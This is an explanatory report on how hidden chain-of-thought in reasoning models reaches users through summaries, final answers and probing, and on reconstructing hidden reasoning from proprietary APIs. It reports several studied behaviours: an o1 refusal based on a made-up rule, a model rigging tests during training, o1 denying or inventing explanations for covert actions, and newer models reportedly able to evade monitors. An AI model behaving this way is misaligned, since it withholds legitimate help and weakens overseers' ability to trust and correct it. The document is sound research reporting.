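# How Hidden Chain-of-Thought Reaches Users Through Summaries, Answers and Probing

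## What is hidden, from whom, and why

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Given a hard question, it may restate the problem, break it into parts, try an approach, drop it and check another before writing the final answer, which is the text addressed to the user. OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (a safety report published with the model) describes models that "can produce a long internal chain of thought before responding to the user". The same model writes the working and the answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the working remains part of its input while it writes the answer. Working that the model's maker does not show in full is called hidden reasoning or the hidden chain of thought.

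Hidden reasoning can make up most of what a model writes. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. In the guide's sample usage record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, which leaves 162, about a seventh, for the customer to read. Hidden and visible passages can also alternate through a long task, because recent models such as GPT-5.5 can write some visible text, go back to reasoning, call a tool such as a search engine, and reason again.

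### Who can read it

OpenAI can read all of the hidden reasoning, and so can its automated monitors, which are separate models instructed to look for signs of misbehaviour. In the system card for o1, its first reasoning model, OpenAI (2024) reported on a simple monitor. The company prompted GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to flag deception in the reasoning and answers that o1-preview had produced for about 100,000 synthetic prompts. The monitor flagged 0.17% of them, and it was right 92% of the time on a small internal test set. With so few flags, it cannot have raised many false alarms, but the number of cases it missed is unknown.

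Developers who build products on OpenAI's models pay for reasoning tokens at the same rate as answer tokens. They can see how many reasoning tokens were used but cannot read them. If a developer sets a low output limit, the model can use all of it on reasoning, and the developer then pays for a response with no visible text. Developers who do not want OpenAI to store their conversations can receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with the next request, so they may have a copy of the reasoning that they cannot read. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison called having to pay for tokens he could not see a "frustrating detail".

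These customers can get a reasoning summary, a shortened account of the hidden reasoning, only if they request it. For the latest models, OpenAI may first require the customer's organisation to verify its identity. Ordinary ChatGPT users see the final answer and, for many requests, a summary of the same kind. A separate model, the summarizer, writes this summary.

Even outside safety testers have worked without the raw reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had no access to o1's hidden reasoning when it evaluated the model before release, so it asked the model for brief accounts of what it had been thinking.

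Some companies, unlike OpenAI, let users read a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model whose reasoning users could read alongside its answer. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, states in its *Reasoning Tokens* documentation that most models and providers return the reasoning, and it names OpenAI's o-series as an exception. As Anthropic's title suggests, reasoning that users can read may not be an honest record of how the model reached its answer. The same doubt applies to hidden reasoning, and the o1 system card calls this an open research question.

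### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the post that introduced o1-preview on 12 September 2024, briefly lists four considerations behind the decision to hide the chain of thought and gives arguments for two of them.

The first reason is monitoring. If the reasoning is legible and reflects what drives the model's behaviour, the company can search it for signs that the model is, for example, manipulating a user. OpenAI argues in the post that this requires the model to have "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form", and so the company "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". The worry is presumably that a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to produce it while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI's researchers later saw this happen in an experiment.

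There is decent evidence that untouched reasoning is worth protecting. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) compares two monitors on a model that was learning to make software pass its tests. One monitor saw only the model's actions, such as code edits. The other also saw its reasoning, and was far better at catching when the model rigged the tests instead of fixing the software. The model often wrote its plan outright, in phrases like "Let's hack".

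The second consideration is that OpenAI did not want users to see "an unaligned chain of thought". This follows from the first. Before release, a company trains its model's answers to be polite, to refuse dangerous requests and to follow its policies. If the company deliberately leaves the reasoning out of that training, the reasoning may contain things it would never allow in an answer. A model asked about explosives might work through some of the chemistry before deciding to refuse. The October edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave, gives a similar example of reasoning about possible answers that would break the rules (OpenAI, 2025).

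So the two safety reasons depend on each other. Not training the reasoning to look presentable keeps it useful to monitors but also makes it unfit to show users. Hiding it avoids the embarrassment of showing it, which removes the main motive for training that would make it less useful to monitors.

OpenAI left o1's reasoning alone only in a narrow sense. It trained the reasoning intensively to be effective, and the 2024 post describes the model learning to refine its strategies and correct its mistakes. The post also reports success from teaching the model OpenAI's safety rules and how to reason about them, which seems to conflict with the statement that policy compliance cannot be trained onto the reasoning. Both can be true if the model learned to think about the rules while no reward depended on whether the reasoning itself obeyed them. The post does not say whether the training worked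 this way.

The other two considerations, user experience and competitive advantage, get no explanation. The first might just mean that few people want to scroll through thousands of words of false starts. The second probably refers to distillation, or training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another. A rival with many of o1's worked solutions could use them to teach its own model to reason. A year later, the Model Spec still listed "competitive reasons" for hiding the reasoning, along with the risk of unaligned content.

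The safety reasons do not obviously require hiding all raw reasoning. OpenAI could have shown the working on a geometry problem and withheld reasoning only where a filter found something objectionable. The 2025 post on detecting misbehaviour suggests something similar, a separate model that summarises or sanitises the reasoning before users see it. But a filter would miss things, and gaps that appeared only on sensitive questions would be conspicuous. The competitive reason covers even the harmless geometry problem, since clean worked solutions are what a rival would most want to copy. Hiding all raw reasoning therefore looks like the product of both motives, though OpenAI has not said how it weighed them.

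The company conceded that hiding the reasoning has disadvantages. To compensate, it trained the model to repeat in its answer any useful ideas from the reasoning, and it showed users the summary.

### Leakage and its three routes

Some of the hidden reasoning is therefore supposed to reach users. Leakage is hidden reasoning that reaches them by a route the company did not intend, or in more detail than it intended. The same idea may or may not be leakage, depending on how it reaches the user. A model that works out in its reasoning that a proof needs a particular lemma, and then explains the lemma in its answer, has done what OpenAI trained it to do. Pasting a paragraph of its notes to itself into the answer would be leakage, even if the notes were harmless. Outsiders have to infer the company's intention from what it publishes, so some cases will stay unclear.

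Hidden reasoning can reach users through the reasoning summary, the final answer, and probing, which means prompting a model to learn what its hidden reasoning says. A small case from the o1 system card illustrates all three. A user asks for help with a study plan, with headings for a self-introduction, reasons for going to China, reasons for choosing the university, and a future career. The hidden reasoning contains a guess that the plan is for a university application, a statement that institutions warn applicants against using AI to cheat, and the conclusion that the model should not write the text: "It's doping." The user receives a one-line refusal with no reason. OpenAI classes the case as a hallucinated policy because the model made up the rule it followed.

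The system card does not show a summary for this exchange, but one might mention that the model was considering whether a study plan counts as academic cheating. OpenAI would intend that disclosure, and it would be useful because the user could reply that the university allows such help. A summary that reproduced the reasoning line by line, including the talk of doping, would reveal more than OpenAI intends. Summaries can also include material that the answer leaves out. In the programmers' guide, the model answers a request for the capital of France with "The capital of France is Paris", while the summary shows that it considered adding a hint of the city's charm and meant to be brief.

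In the real case, the final answer included nothing from the model's reasoning. If the model had explained that it believed application essays were off limits, it would have shared a useful idea from that reasoning, as intended. Telling the user "Hence I should not produce final text" would instead have leaked a sentence the model had written for itself.

The remaining route requires the user to act. A user puzzled by the refusal might ask the model why it refused, or tell it to print its thoughts word for word. If the model printed them accurately, the user would have the passage about doping that OpenAI had withheld.

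A model's account of itself can be badly wrong. According to the programmers' guide, in an ordinary multi-step conversation the model keeps the earlier questions and answers in its context but discards the earlier reasoning. A model asked about its thoughts one message later may therefore have no record of them, and may compose a plausible account instead. Apollo put o1 in situations that rewarded working covertly against its developers or users, then interviewed it about what it had done. In 99% of those interviews, o1 denied the action or made up a false explanation. Apollo had designed the scenarios to provoke scheming, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday use.

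### Where training comes in

Leakage matters beyond trade secrets and awkward moments because it is connected to how companies train their models. These models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task. A grader, which is a program or another model, scores each attempt, and the score becomes the reward. For a coding task, the grader might run the software's tests and give a point if they pass. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely.

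A model's attempt at a training task includes its reasoning as well as its answer. Training pressure on the reasoning is any reward or penalty that makes some kinds of reasoning more likely after training. The most direct form is penalizing the reasoning for its content, which OpenAI said in 2024 it could not do if monitoring was to work. Grading only the answer is less obviously risky, but a penalty on the answer may still change the reasoning because the same model writes both.

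If hidden reasoning keeps turning up in answers, the company has good reason to stop it, and the natural way is to penalize answers that contain it. The penalty might teach the model only to keep its reasoning out of the answer, but it might also change what the model writes in that reasoning. The central question is whether a developer can keep a model's reasoning hidden from users without also putting training pressure on it.

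The concern is monitorability, which is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect or predict misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists the monitoring of reasoning among the company's main layers of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra adds that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding rests largely on tests in which the researchers told the model to try to evade them.

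Inc. Russia, summarising OpenAI's research on its models from GPT-5 to Astra, reports that newer models can more often solve hard problems without writing out the steps. It says the causes include architecture, training methods and the wish to save on computation. This change does not by itself implicate leakage, and any harm from leakage, or from efforts to prevent it, has to be distinguished from the effects of these other causes.

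## Reasoning summaries: how they are made and what they let through

The model that writes the summary is separate from the one that reasons and answers. The summary therefore depends on both what the reasoning model wrote and what the summarizer did with it, and users cannot check either.

### From raw reasoning to displayed text

Suppose a programmer asks Claude, Anthropic's model, why a program keeps crashing. Claude may write several thousand tokens of reasoning. Anthropic's software passes this text to the summarizer with a prompt explaining how to condense it. The summarizer writes a few paragraphs, and the programmer reads those instead of the reasoning.

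Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, an older guide for programmers, describes this arrangement for Claude 4 models. The summarizer is meant to preserve the key ideas of the reasoning without adding much delay. The reasoning model does not see the summary and writes its answer from its own reasoning, so a summarizer's mistake cannot affect the answer. But the user and the model have read different texts, so if the summarizer makes up an idea and the user asks about it, the model has no record of where the idea came from.

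Users can easily overlook that a second, typically cheaper model writes the summaries. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) prints summaries from Claude and GPT models that are written in the first person, as in "Now I'm checking if these triangles have special properties". A sentence like that looks like the reasoning model's own note.

Besides condensing the reasoning, the summarizer has to leave out whatever the company does not want users to read. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* suggests what that might be. The gpt-oss models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so developers who do can read all of the reasoning. OpenAI advises these developers not to show it to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal rules from the developer's instructions. For example, a shop's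 chatbot that has been instructed never to offer a discount above 10% might go over that rule in its reasoning when a customer haggles.

Summaries could also expose passwords and other secrets. Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from work sessions that programmers had posted online. They repeatedly found that when a user asked a model to clean up a session, the model listed in its reasoning the sensitive details it needed to remove. A faithful summary of that reasoning would put the secrets back on the screen and in any copy of the session the user later shared.

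A company can try to make the summarizer filter content by prompting it, training it, or both. OpenAI trained the summarizer for its o1 models to avoid content that its policies forbid. Since a separate model writes the summary, this training doesn't have to reward or penalise the reasoning itself. *Extended thinking*, Amazon's guide for customers who use Claude through its cloud service, AWS, says that the summarizer's prompt may change. Summaries of the same reasoning could therefore differ from one month to the next.

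### What the companies show now

Anthropic has gradually shown less reasoning to developers who build on its models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its reasoning in full. With Claude 4, Anthropic switched to summaries, and the rare customer who needed the full text had to ask the sales team. Claude 5 and later models, along with Claude Mythos Preview, return no readable reasoning by default. According to Anthropic's current documentation, reasoning is already on in these models, but the display setting starts at "omitted", and developers have to change it to "summarized" to get a readable account.

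These settings affect what people see, but the model still gets its full reasoning back. Anthropic explains in a help article that its programming interface (API), like OpenAI's, can give customers the reasoning in encrypted form for their software to send back with each new message. Someone who follows the conversation through summaries therefore sees much less of the reasoning than the model does.

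Developers who request a reasoning summary from OpenAI can set it to "concise", "detailed" or "auto", but not every model supports every setting. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, JD42 complained that concise summaries had stopped arriving. A reply quoted OpenAI's guide, according to which the company's computer-use model supported concise summaries, o4-mini supported detailed ones, and "auto" selected the most detailed kind available.

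Requesting a summary does not guarantee one. In another forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers complained that o3 and o3-pro often returned none. Someone who apparently worked at OpenAI replied that this was known and expected under some conditions, particularly when the developer had given the model tools, and that OpenAI planned to extend GPT-5's improved summary system to the older models. The model may therefore have reasoned even when the summary is empty. A short summary could mean that the model reasoned little or that the summarizer cut a lot, because developers can also choose how much the model reasons. OpenAI's newer guide, which uses gpt-6.2-astra in its examples, lists effort levels from "none" to "max" on some models.

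Google's Gemini models hide their reasoning as well. Panfilov and colleagues tested the programming interfaces of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in early July 2026. All three companies had stopped returning the reasoning as plain text and were sending customers an encrypted copy instead. Customers could read either a heavily condensed summary or nothing.

All of these are settings for developers. Someone who uses an app built on one of these models sees only what the app's developer chooses to pass on. If no summary appears, the developer may not have requested one, the company may not have produced one, or the app may not display it.

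A summary may still be useful to a competitor. Panfilov and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues sent 10,000 prompts to GPT-5.4 mini and collected its answers and summaries. Zhang's group trained one model to reconstruct long passages of reasoning from this material, then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the reconstructions. The small model scored 76.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% after training on the answers alone.

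The reconstructions only approximated GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning. They drew on the answers as well as the summaries, so the gain does not show how much the summaries contributed. But the result suggests that text a company displays can partly substitute for text it hides. It is debatable whether this counts as leakage, since OpenAI meant to display every word that Zhang's group collected. Omitting summaries by default, as Anthropic now does, would do little to stop a rival, who could change the setting.

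### How OpenAI tested the o1 summarizer

OpenAI published a test of its summarizer in the o1 system card of December 2024. It ran the test on o1-preview, the earlier version of the model, and treated the results as indicative for o1 because both used the same summarizer.

OpenAI ran o1-preview on its standard refusal evaluation, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. In 0.06% of completions, the summary contained disallowed content but the final answer did not. OpenAI interprets these as cases in which the summarizer "introduced additional harmful content". It also tested prompts meant to make the model reproduce its training data and found no improper copying in the summaries.

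The comparison does not support OpenAI's reading of the 0.06%, because it leaves out the hidden reasoning. Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's house, and the model refuses. The model might have named a way of opening the lock in its reasoning before deciding not to help, and the summarizer might have repeated it. Or the model might have noted only that the request was about burglary, and the summarizer might have made up the technique. OpenAI's test would count both cases the same way, as a summary with disallowed content next to an answer without any. OpenAI could have told them apart by comparing the summary with the raw reasoning, which it had.

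The first possibility is plausible. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reason about cars that are easy to steal, but to put only advice for carmakers in its answer. The answer was harmless, but the recovered reasoning named vulnerable makes and described how thieves start them. A summarizer could have passed on plenty of harmful material from that reasoning without inventing any. OpenAI argued for hiding o1's reasoning partly because it might contain things unfit for an answer, so at least some of the 0.06% could easily have come from the reasoning itself.

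The figure is also a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. Most people ask for recipes, code or help with an email, which gives a summarizer little disallowed content to repeat. The rate across all conversations is probably lower, but it could be higher for users who work hard to get around the rules. The standard evaluation was easy for o1-preview, whose answers avoided unsafe content 99.5% of the time. That rate fell to 93.4% on a harder set of requests, but the system card reports the summary test only for the standard set.

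OpenAI does not give the number of completions behind the 0.06%, so it could be one case in about 1,700 completions or dozens in a much larger set. The count excludes responses in which the answer also broke the rules. The test also could not detect summaries that revealed a developer's private instructions, or harmless summaries that misrepresented the model's reasoning. The result is therefore evidence only that the 2024 summarizer rarely showed forbidden content when the answer did not, at least on fairly easy prompts.

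### Summaries compared with recovered reasoning

Checking a summary's accuracy requires comparing it with the reasoning it came from. Panfilov and colleagues compared the two by length and content, using a method they had found for recovering hidden reasoning. The companies have since blocked that method.

To compare lengths, they ran several Claude models on programming problems from Codeforces, a competition website. The hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. This comparison is more reliable than their other one because Anthropic reports the number of reasoning tokens, which it needs for billing, so errors in the recovered text would not change the ratio. But the summary may keep much more than a fifth of the ideas, since one line may be enough to describe a calculation that the model tried three times.

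To compare content, the researchers used problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They kept only cases where the recovered text was within 5% of the length the company reported. That left 18 problems solved by Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 solved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used AI models to flag possible discrepancies and read every pair of texts themselves.

In 9 of the 18 Opus cases, the answer appeared in the reasoning before the model had derived it. This suggests that the model remembered or guessed the answer and then checked it. In 8 of those 9 cases, the answer also came early in the summary, so a reader could have noticed.

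The ninth case is about a rectangle inside a circle. The recovered reasoning and the summary both open with the answer, 293, and then go through the same calculation. The calculation begins "Let me verify by computing" in the recovered reasoning, but "Let me set up coordinates" in the summary. The summarizer changed only a few words, but this removed the indication that the calculation was a check, so a reader could think that the model had used it to find the answer.

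Another Opus summary left out much more. The problem gives the side lengths and two angles of a five-sided figure and asks for the smallest possible sum of the distances from a point to its corners. In the summary, the model seems to make steady progress, starting with the law of cosines, finding two lengths, noticing some right triangles and setting up coordinates. In the recovered reasoning, the model first identifies the question as a known AIME problem and gives the correct answer, 60. It then places the problem in the wrong year's competition and tries to recall the answer again, coming up with 38 and 387 before it starts calculating. None of this is in the opening of the summary. Panfilov and colleagues list the rectangle problem as the only exception among the nine cases, so this example presumably comes from outside the 18.

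The omission matters to anyone who uses the summary to decide how far to trust the model. Deriving an answer suggests that the model might solve a similar problem with different numbers, while remembering the answer from a past competition is much weaker evidence of that.

Summaries can also make a guess look like a result. On a problem about the area of a region, Opus's reasoning included a guess, followed by a question mark, that the known answer came from an area involving 225. Opus then dropped the guess and calculated the area as 507√3. The summary gives the figure with 225 as the region's area, without the question mark, and gives 507√3 a few lines later. A reader could see that the two figures conflict but could not tell from the summary that the first was a discarded guess.

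One summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning left out almost all of it. The problem was to find the probability that, when twelve letters are paired at random and the pairs are listed alphabetically, the last pair contains a particular letter. The recovered reasoning consists mostly of terse notes in which the model counts the pairings and arrives at 128/693, followed by a few remarks about how to present the answer. The summary covers only those remarks and contains no mathematics. It includes the opinion that a step-by-step approach is "a great way to clarify things", which has no clear counterpart in the recovered text. It also mentions a plan to focus on "unique words first", apparently a garbled version of a note that no two pairs could begin with the same letter.

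The summary in this last example also hides the style of the reasoning. The recovered notes are clipped and hard to follow, with phrases such as "divide 15: 128/693" run together, while the summary is chatty and fluent. Panfilov and colleagues found compressed and sometimes nearly unreadable reasoning across OpenAI's GPT models, and they worry that summaries cover it up. Someone who read only the summaries would not know how hard the raw reasoning might be for a human monitor to follow.

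The researchers think these errors are consistent with a weaker model summarising a stronger one. Timing might also contribute. Anthropic lets developers receive the summary in pieces, so that users have something to read while they wait. A summarizer that begins before the reasoning ends could include a guess that the model later abandons. That would explain the stray 225, though probably not the rectangle problem, in which the missing words came right at the start.

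The content comparison is limited to 33 cases from one competition, and the researchers kept only cases they had recovered cleanly, which may not be typical. The problems had been public for over a year, so the models had probably seen many of the answers. On new problems, they might state the answer first much less often. The most important limitation is that the researchers had no official copy of the raw reasoning to compare with. They relied on another model to write out the hidden text, and that model could have changed a phrase without noticeably changing the length. This kind of error is most likely to affect the rectangle example, which depends on a few words. It is much less likely to affect the letter-pairing example, because a model is very unlikely to add a page of correct mathematics by mistake.

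Panfilov and colleagues also conclude that misleading summaries are harmful because users who cannot see the reasoning have few other ways to monitor a model. Leaving commercial motives aside, they would prefer companies to show the full reasoning, since millions of users could then watch for problems that a few safety researchers might miss. They suggest starting with older models. However, their car-theft experiment shows a drawback of this policy, and they acknowledge that hiding the reasoning lets a model consider harmful information without revealing it to users.

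### Measuring what a summary keeps and adds

The examples show that a summary can fail by leaving out things that were in the reasoning or by including things that were not. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, use a separate measure for each kind of failure. Both measures start by breaking the reasoning and the summary into items, such as intermediate results in a calculation.

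The first measure is recall, the share of the source's items that the summary keeps:

recall = source items kept ÷ source items

The second is the bad-item rate, the share of the summary's items that are absent from the source or contradict it:

bad-item rate = summary items absent from or contradicting the source ÷ summary items

Suppose the hidden reasoning contains 10 items, and the summary includes 3 of them plus 1 that isn't in the reasoning. Recall, the share of the reasoning's items that the summary keeps, is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. The bad-item rate, the share of the summary's items that are wrong, is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25.

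Cao and Xie developed their summarizer for a different purpose, to help a model reason for longer. Models tend to get worse as the text in front of them grows, so they stopped the model after about 4,000 tokens of reasoning, replaced most of that text with a summary of at most 512 tokens, and let the model continue. They trained the summarizer by rewarding summaries that would lead the model to continue much as it would have from the full text.

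Cao and Xie measured the results on 512 passages of reasoning for each kind of task. On mathematics problems, one small summarizer had a recall of 0.22 before training, and 0.295 of its items were bad. Training raised recall only slightly, to 0.27, but cut the bad-item rate to 0.068. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle played on a grid, training raised recall from 0.33 to 0.57 and cut the bad-item rate from 0.123 to 0.024. A very short summary can contain fewer errors because there is less in it. When the untrained summarizer was limited to 128 tokens on the mathematics problems, its recall halved to 0.11, but its bad-item rate also fell, to 0.130.

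These numbers do not describe the summaries in ChatGPT or Claude, which come from other models with other instructions and have a different goal. A summary meant to help a model continue should keep as much useful information as it can, while one meant for display should keep the helpful parts of the reasoning and drop whatever the company wants to withhold. High recall in a displayed summary could therefore be good or bad, depending on which items the summarizer kept. To measure leakage, a company would have to calculate recall separately for the items it wanted to hide, and aim for zero.

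The measures can also miss misleading summaries. In the rectangle problem, the summary keeps nearly all the mathematics and adds nothing false, so it would score well on both. The missing words are not a mathematical result, so a program that checks for results would not detect the omission. The same program might count the discarded 225 as correctly kept, because the number appears in both texts.

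Cao and Xie found a similar case among their own summaries. They gave a model 64 multiplication problems to solve in order and interrupted it partway through the thirteenth. The untrained summarizer wrote out one complete problem without indicating that it was part of a list. The model solved it and behaved as if the whole task were finished. After training, the share of summaries that recorded which problems were done rose from 51.8% to 90.0%, and the share of correct answers across all 64 problems rose from 72.9% to 82.2%.

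Low recall does not prevent leakage either. In the worked example, the summarizer dropped seven of the ten items, but one of the three it kept could be private. If the reasoning belongs to the shop's chatbot, the summary might include the private 10% limit on discounts, and the invented item might be a claim to have compared prices with other shops. The customer would then know the rule that the shop wanted to keep quiet and believe in a price check that never took place.

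## How hidden reasoning shows up in the final answer

A separate summarizer can filter the reasoning summary, but the reasoning model writes the final answer itself, with all its reasoning still in its input. The reasoning therefore affects nearly every answer, if only through its conclusion. Sometimes the model also writes reasoning where the answer should be.

### Why the answer depends on the reasoning

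A language model chooses each token by calculating how likely every possible next token is, given all the text so far. If x is the user's prompt, t is the reasoning, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is:

P(y | x, t) = P(y₁ | x, t) × P(y₂ | x, t, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, t, y₁, y₂) × …

The reasoning t appears in every factor, so it can influence every word of the answer. In a simple example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The displayed account of its reasoning shows three divisions that lead to 21. The answer then names the method, Euclid's algorithm, and explains it. Because the model's input already contains the result, the model is very likely to write 21 again.

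The formula doesn't specify how much a model uses its reasoning. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Leaky Thoughts* on open models acting as personal assistants, each with a user's profile in its prompt. For example, when a profile listed the user as "Female", the researchers waited for the model to finish reasoning, changed "Female" to "Woman" throughout the reasoning, and let the model write its answer. If the answer contained "Woman", the model had probably taken the word from its reasoning. They repeated the test with the two words swapped, in case models preferred one of them, and did the same with two ways of writing a phone number. Most models tended to use the version in the prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B relied least on their reasoning.

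This test probably understates the influence of reasoning in general, because the model could find the same fact in both the prompt and the reasoning, while the result of a long calculation exists only in the reasoning. Even for facts in the prompt, Green and colleagues got a clearer effect when they replaced all personal data in the reasoning with placeholders. On average, the models' score for sharing details they were supposed to share fell by about 8 percentage points, and their score for protecting the rest rose by about 3. The privacy scores of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ did not change, which fits the results of the word-swapping test.

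### Ideas the model is meant to repeat

In 2024, OpenAI trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from its hidden reasoning in its answer. Without this training, a model might leave them out. For example, if a grader checks only the result of a calculation and the correct result is 21, an answer of just "21" earns full marks but gives the user no reasoning to check. OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the company taught o1 to include these ideas, or how often the model succeeds.

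Which ideas from the hidden reasoning are useful depends on the user. A student with a geometry problem mostly wants the method that worked. A programmer looking for a bug may care just as much about the explanations the model ruled out, because otherwise she might spend an afternoon checking them. Neither can tell from the answer what else was in the reasoning, or whether the model copied an explanation from its reasoning or composed it while writing the answer.

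During long tasks, some of Claude's newer models write short progress updates between tool calls. Anthropic gives the example "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token", followed by a note that the model is about to edit the file. A developer can choose to receive these updates as readable text while the rest of the reasoning stays hidden. The user then learns what the model found and what it will do next, but not the reasoning behind either.

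### Reasoning that ends up in the wrong place

A model writes its reasoning and answer as one continuous text, so it has to mark where the reasoning stops. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) explains how OpenAI's gpt-oss models do this. The model writes one special marker to label its reasoning as analysis and another to label its answer. Software reads the markers and sends each passage to the right place. Ronacher calls the division "a learned convention" because the model keeps its reasoning out of the answer only as a result of training.

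The software uses markers to separate the reasoning from the answer and does not check whether the text after them reads like an answer. If a model marks the end of its reasoning too early and then continues reasoning, the user sees the rest of the reasoning.

Green and colleagues observed DeepSeek-R1 reasoning in its visible output after it had closed its reasoning section. The model was booking a restaurant table for a user whose profile it held, and someone asked for the user's age. Its reasoning concluded that a restaurant didn't need this information, and it correctly responded "I refuse to answer". It then wrote "Okay, let me try to work through this step by step" and went over the whole question again in the visible output. There it stated that the user was 41, noted that the answer should not include personal data, and refused again.

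To measure how common this was, the researchers used 4,160 prompts, which combined 20 invented user profiles, 26 details per profile and 8 situations, such as a restaurant or medical booking. They searched the answers for phrases that often open a passage of reasoning, such as "Okay," "Alright," and "I need to". On average, 5.55% of answers contained one. The rate was 6.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 26.4% for s1, a research model with 32 billion parameters. If the average weights the study's eight reasoning models equally, the seven models other than s1 averaged about 2.6%.

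Searching for phrases is a crude method, because a good answer can open with "Okay," and a model can slip into reasoning without using any of the phrases. The count excludes outputs in which the model never wrote the closing marker, which the researchers reported separately. They tested only open models from 2025 or earlier, because they needed to see the raw reasoning. The rates are therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude, whose makers can look for stray reasoning before release and train against it, although penalising it in answers may also change the reasoning.

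The 5.55% figure also doesn't measure how often private information got out. To study such disclosures, Green and colleagues read 100 answers that revealed something they shouldn't have. Only 9.4% of these cases involved reasoning that had spilled into the answer. In 39.8%, by far the largest group, the model had misunderstood what the situation called for. In another 10.9%, it assumed that sharing was acceptable because someone had asked. Most of these disclosures were thus bad decisions about what to put in the answer, so keeping the reasoning completely separate from the answer would not have prevented them.

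Boundary failures seem more common when a developer turns reasoning off to save time or money. One way to do this is to insert an empty reasoning section at the start of the model's output, so that the reasoning appears finished and the model should go straight to the answer. Sometimes the model reasons anyway. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, the model did this, wrote that the user was 34, and then refused to reveal the user's age.

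Giga's *stop thinking out loud* describes a fault in the company's own real-time assistants, which sometimes leaked their reasoning into their replies. Giga replayed conversations prone to this problem. The leak occurred in 15 of 29 replays with reasoning off and in none of 36 with reasoning on. The difference is much too large to put down to chance, though zero in 36 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Giga had picked the conversations most likely to fail, so 15 in 29 is not an estimate for ordinary conversations. Leaving reasoning on also delayed the start of some replies by one to four seconds, so it was not a full solution for the company.

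These cases differ from DeepSeek-R1's restaurant booking because a model with its reasoning turned off has no hidden reasoning to leak. Instead, the user sees text that would have been hidden under other settings. The cases suggest that a model that has learned to reason before answering will sometimes do so in the visible text when its hidden reasoning is turned off.

One such place is a tool call, the text a model writes to operate another program. Ronacher reports that older models with reasoning turned off sometimes wrote their thoughts into the command-line tool, as text for the computer to discard. A user who opened the command log could read the thoughts. He does not say how often this happened or name the models.

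Anthropic acknowledges a related problem in its documentation. With reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 5 can occasionally write a tool call as ordinary text or include internal formatting tags in what the user sees. In both cases the model fails to keep different kinds of output apart, but the stray text doesn't necessarily contain reasoning. Anthropic's later models give developers fewer chances to run into the problem. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, rejects any request to turn reasoning off.

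The evidence for reasoning in code comments is weaker. *model reasoning appearing outside signed thinking blocks*, a post by someone testing software that connects to Claude, quotes comments from a Python program that the model wrote during a tool call. The model seems to change its mind in them, with phrases such as "Wait - looking at the verify function". The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with a language model, and the trace is unverified. Even if the trace is genuine, a model may write such comments simply to plan its code. Without seeing the hidden reasoning, a reader cannot tell whether the comments repeat it, continue it or are unrelated to it.

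### Reconstructing the reasoning

A reader can also try to work out the hidden reasoning from what the company does show. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) automated this in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. In their experiment on GPT-5.4 mini, a small student model learned more from reconstructed reasoning than from answers alone.

Their method needs a helper model whose reasoning is public. They used DeepSeek-R1, and in other runs a much smaller and weaker relative of it. They collected the helper's reasoning on 10,000 problems and had another model condense each piece into a summary in the style of the ones that GPT-5.4 mini displays. They then trained a reconstruction model to go backwards, from the problem x, answer y and summary b to the full reasoning t. Training minimised the average of:

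−log P(t | x, y, b)

This quantity is small when the reconstruction model assigns a high probability to the reasoning that the helper wrote. Finally, the researchers gave the reconstruction model problems, answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, and trained the student on the reasoning it reconstructed. Collecting 10,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini cost about $173.

The student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, performed very differently depending on what it learned from. MATH500 is a mathematics benchmark, and JEEBench is a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics questions.

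| What the student was trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Reconstructions from answers, with R1 as helper | 71.8% | 41.6% |
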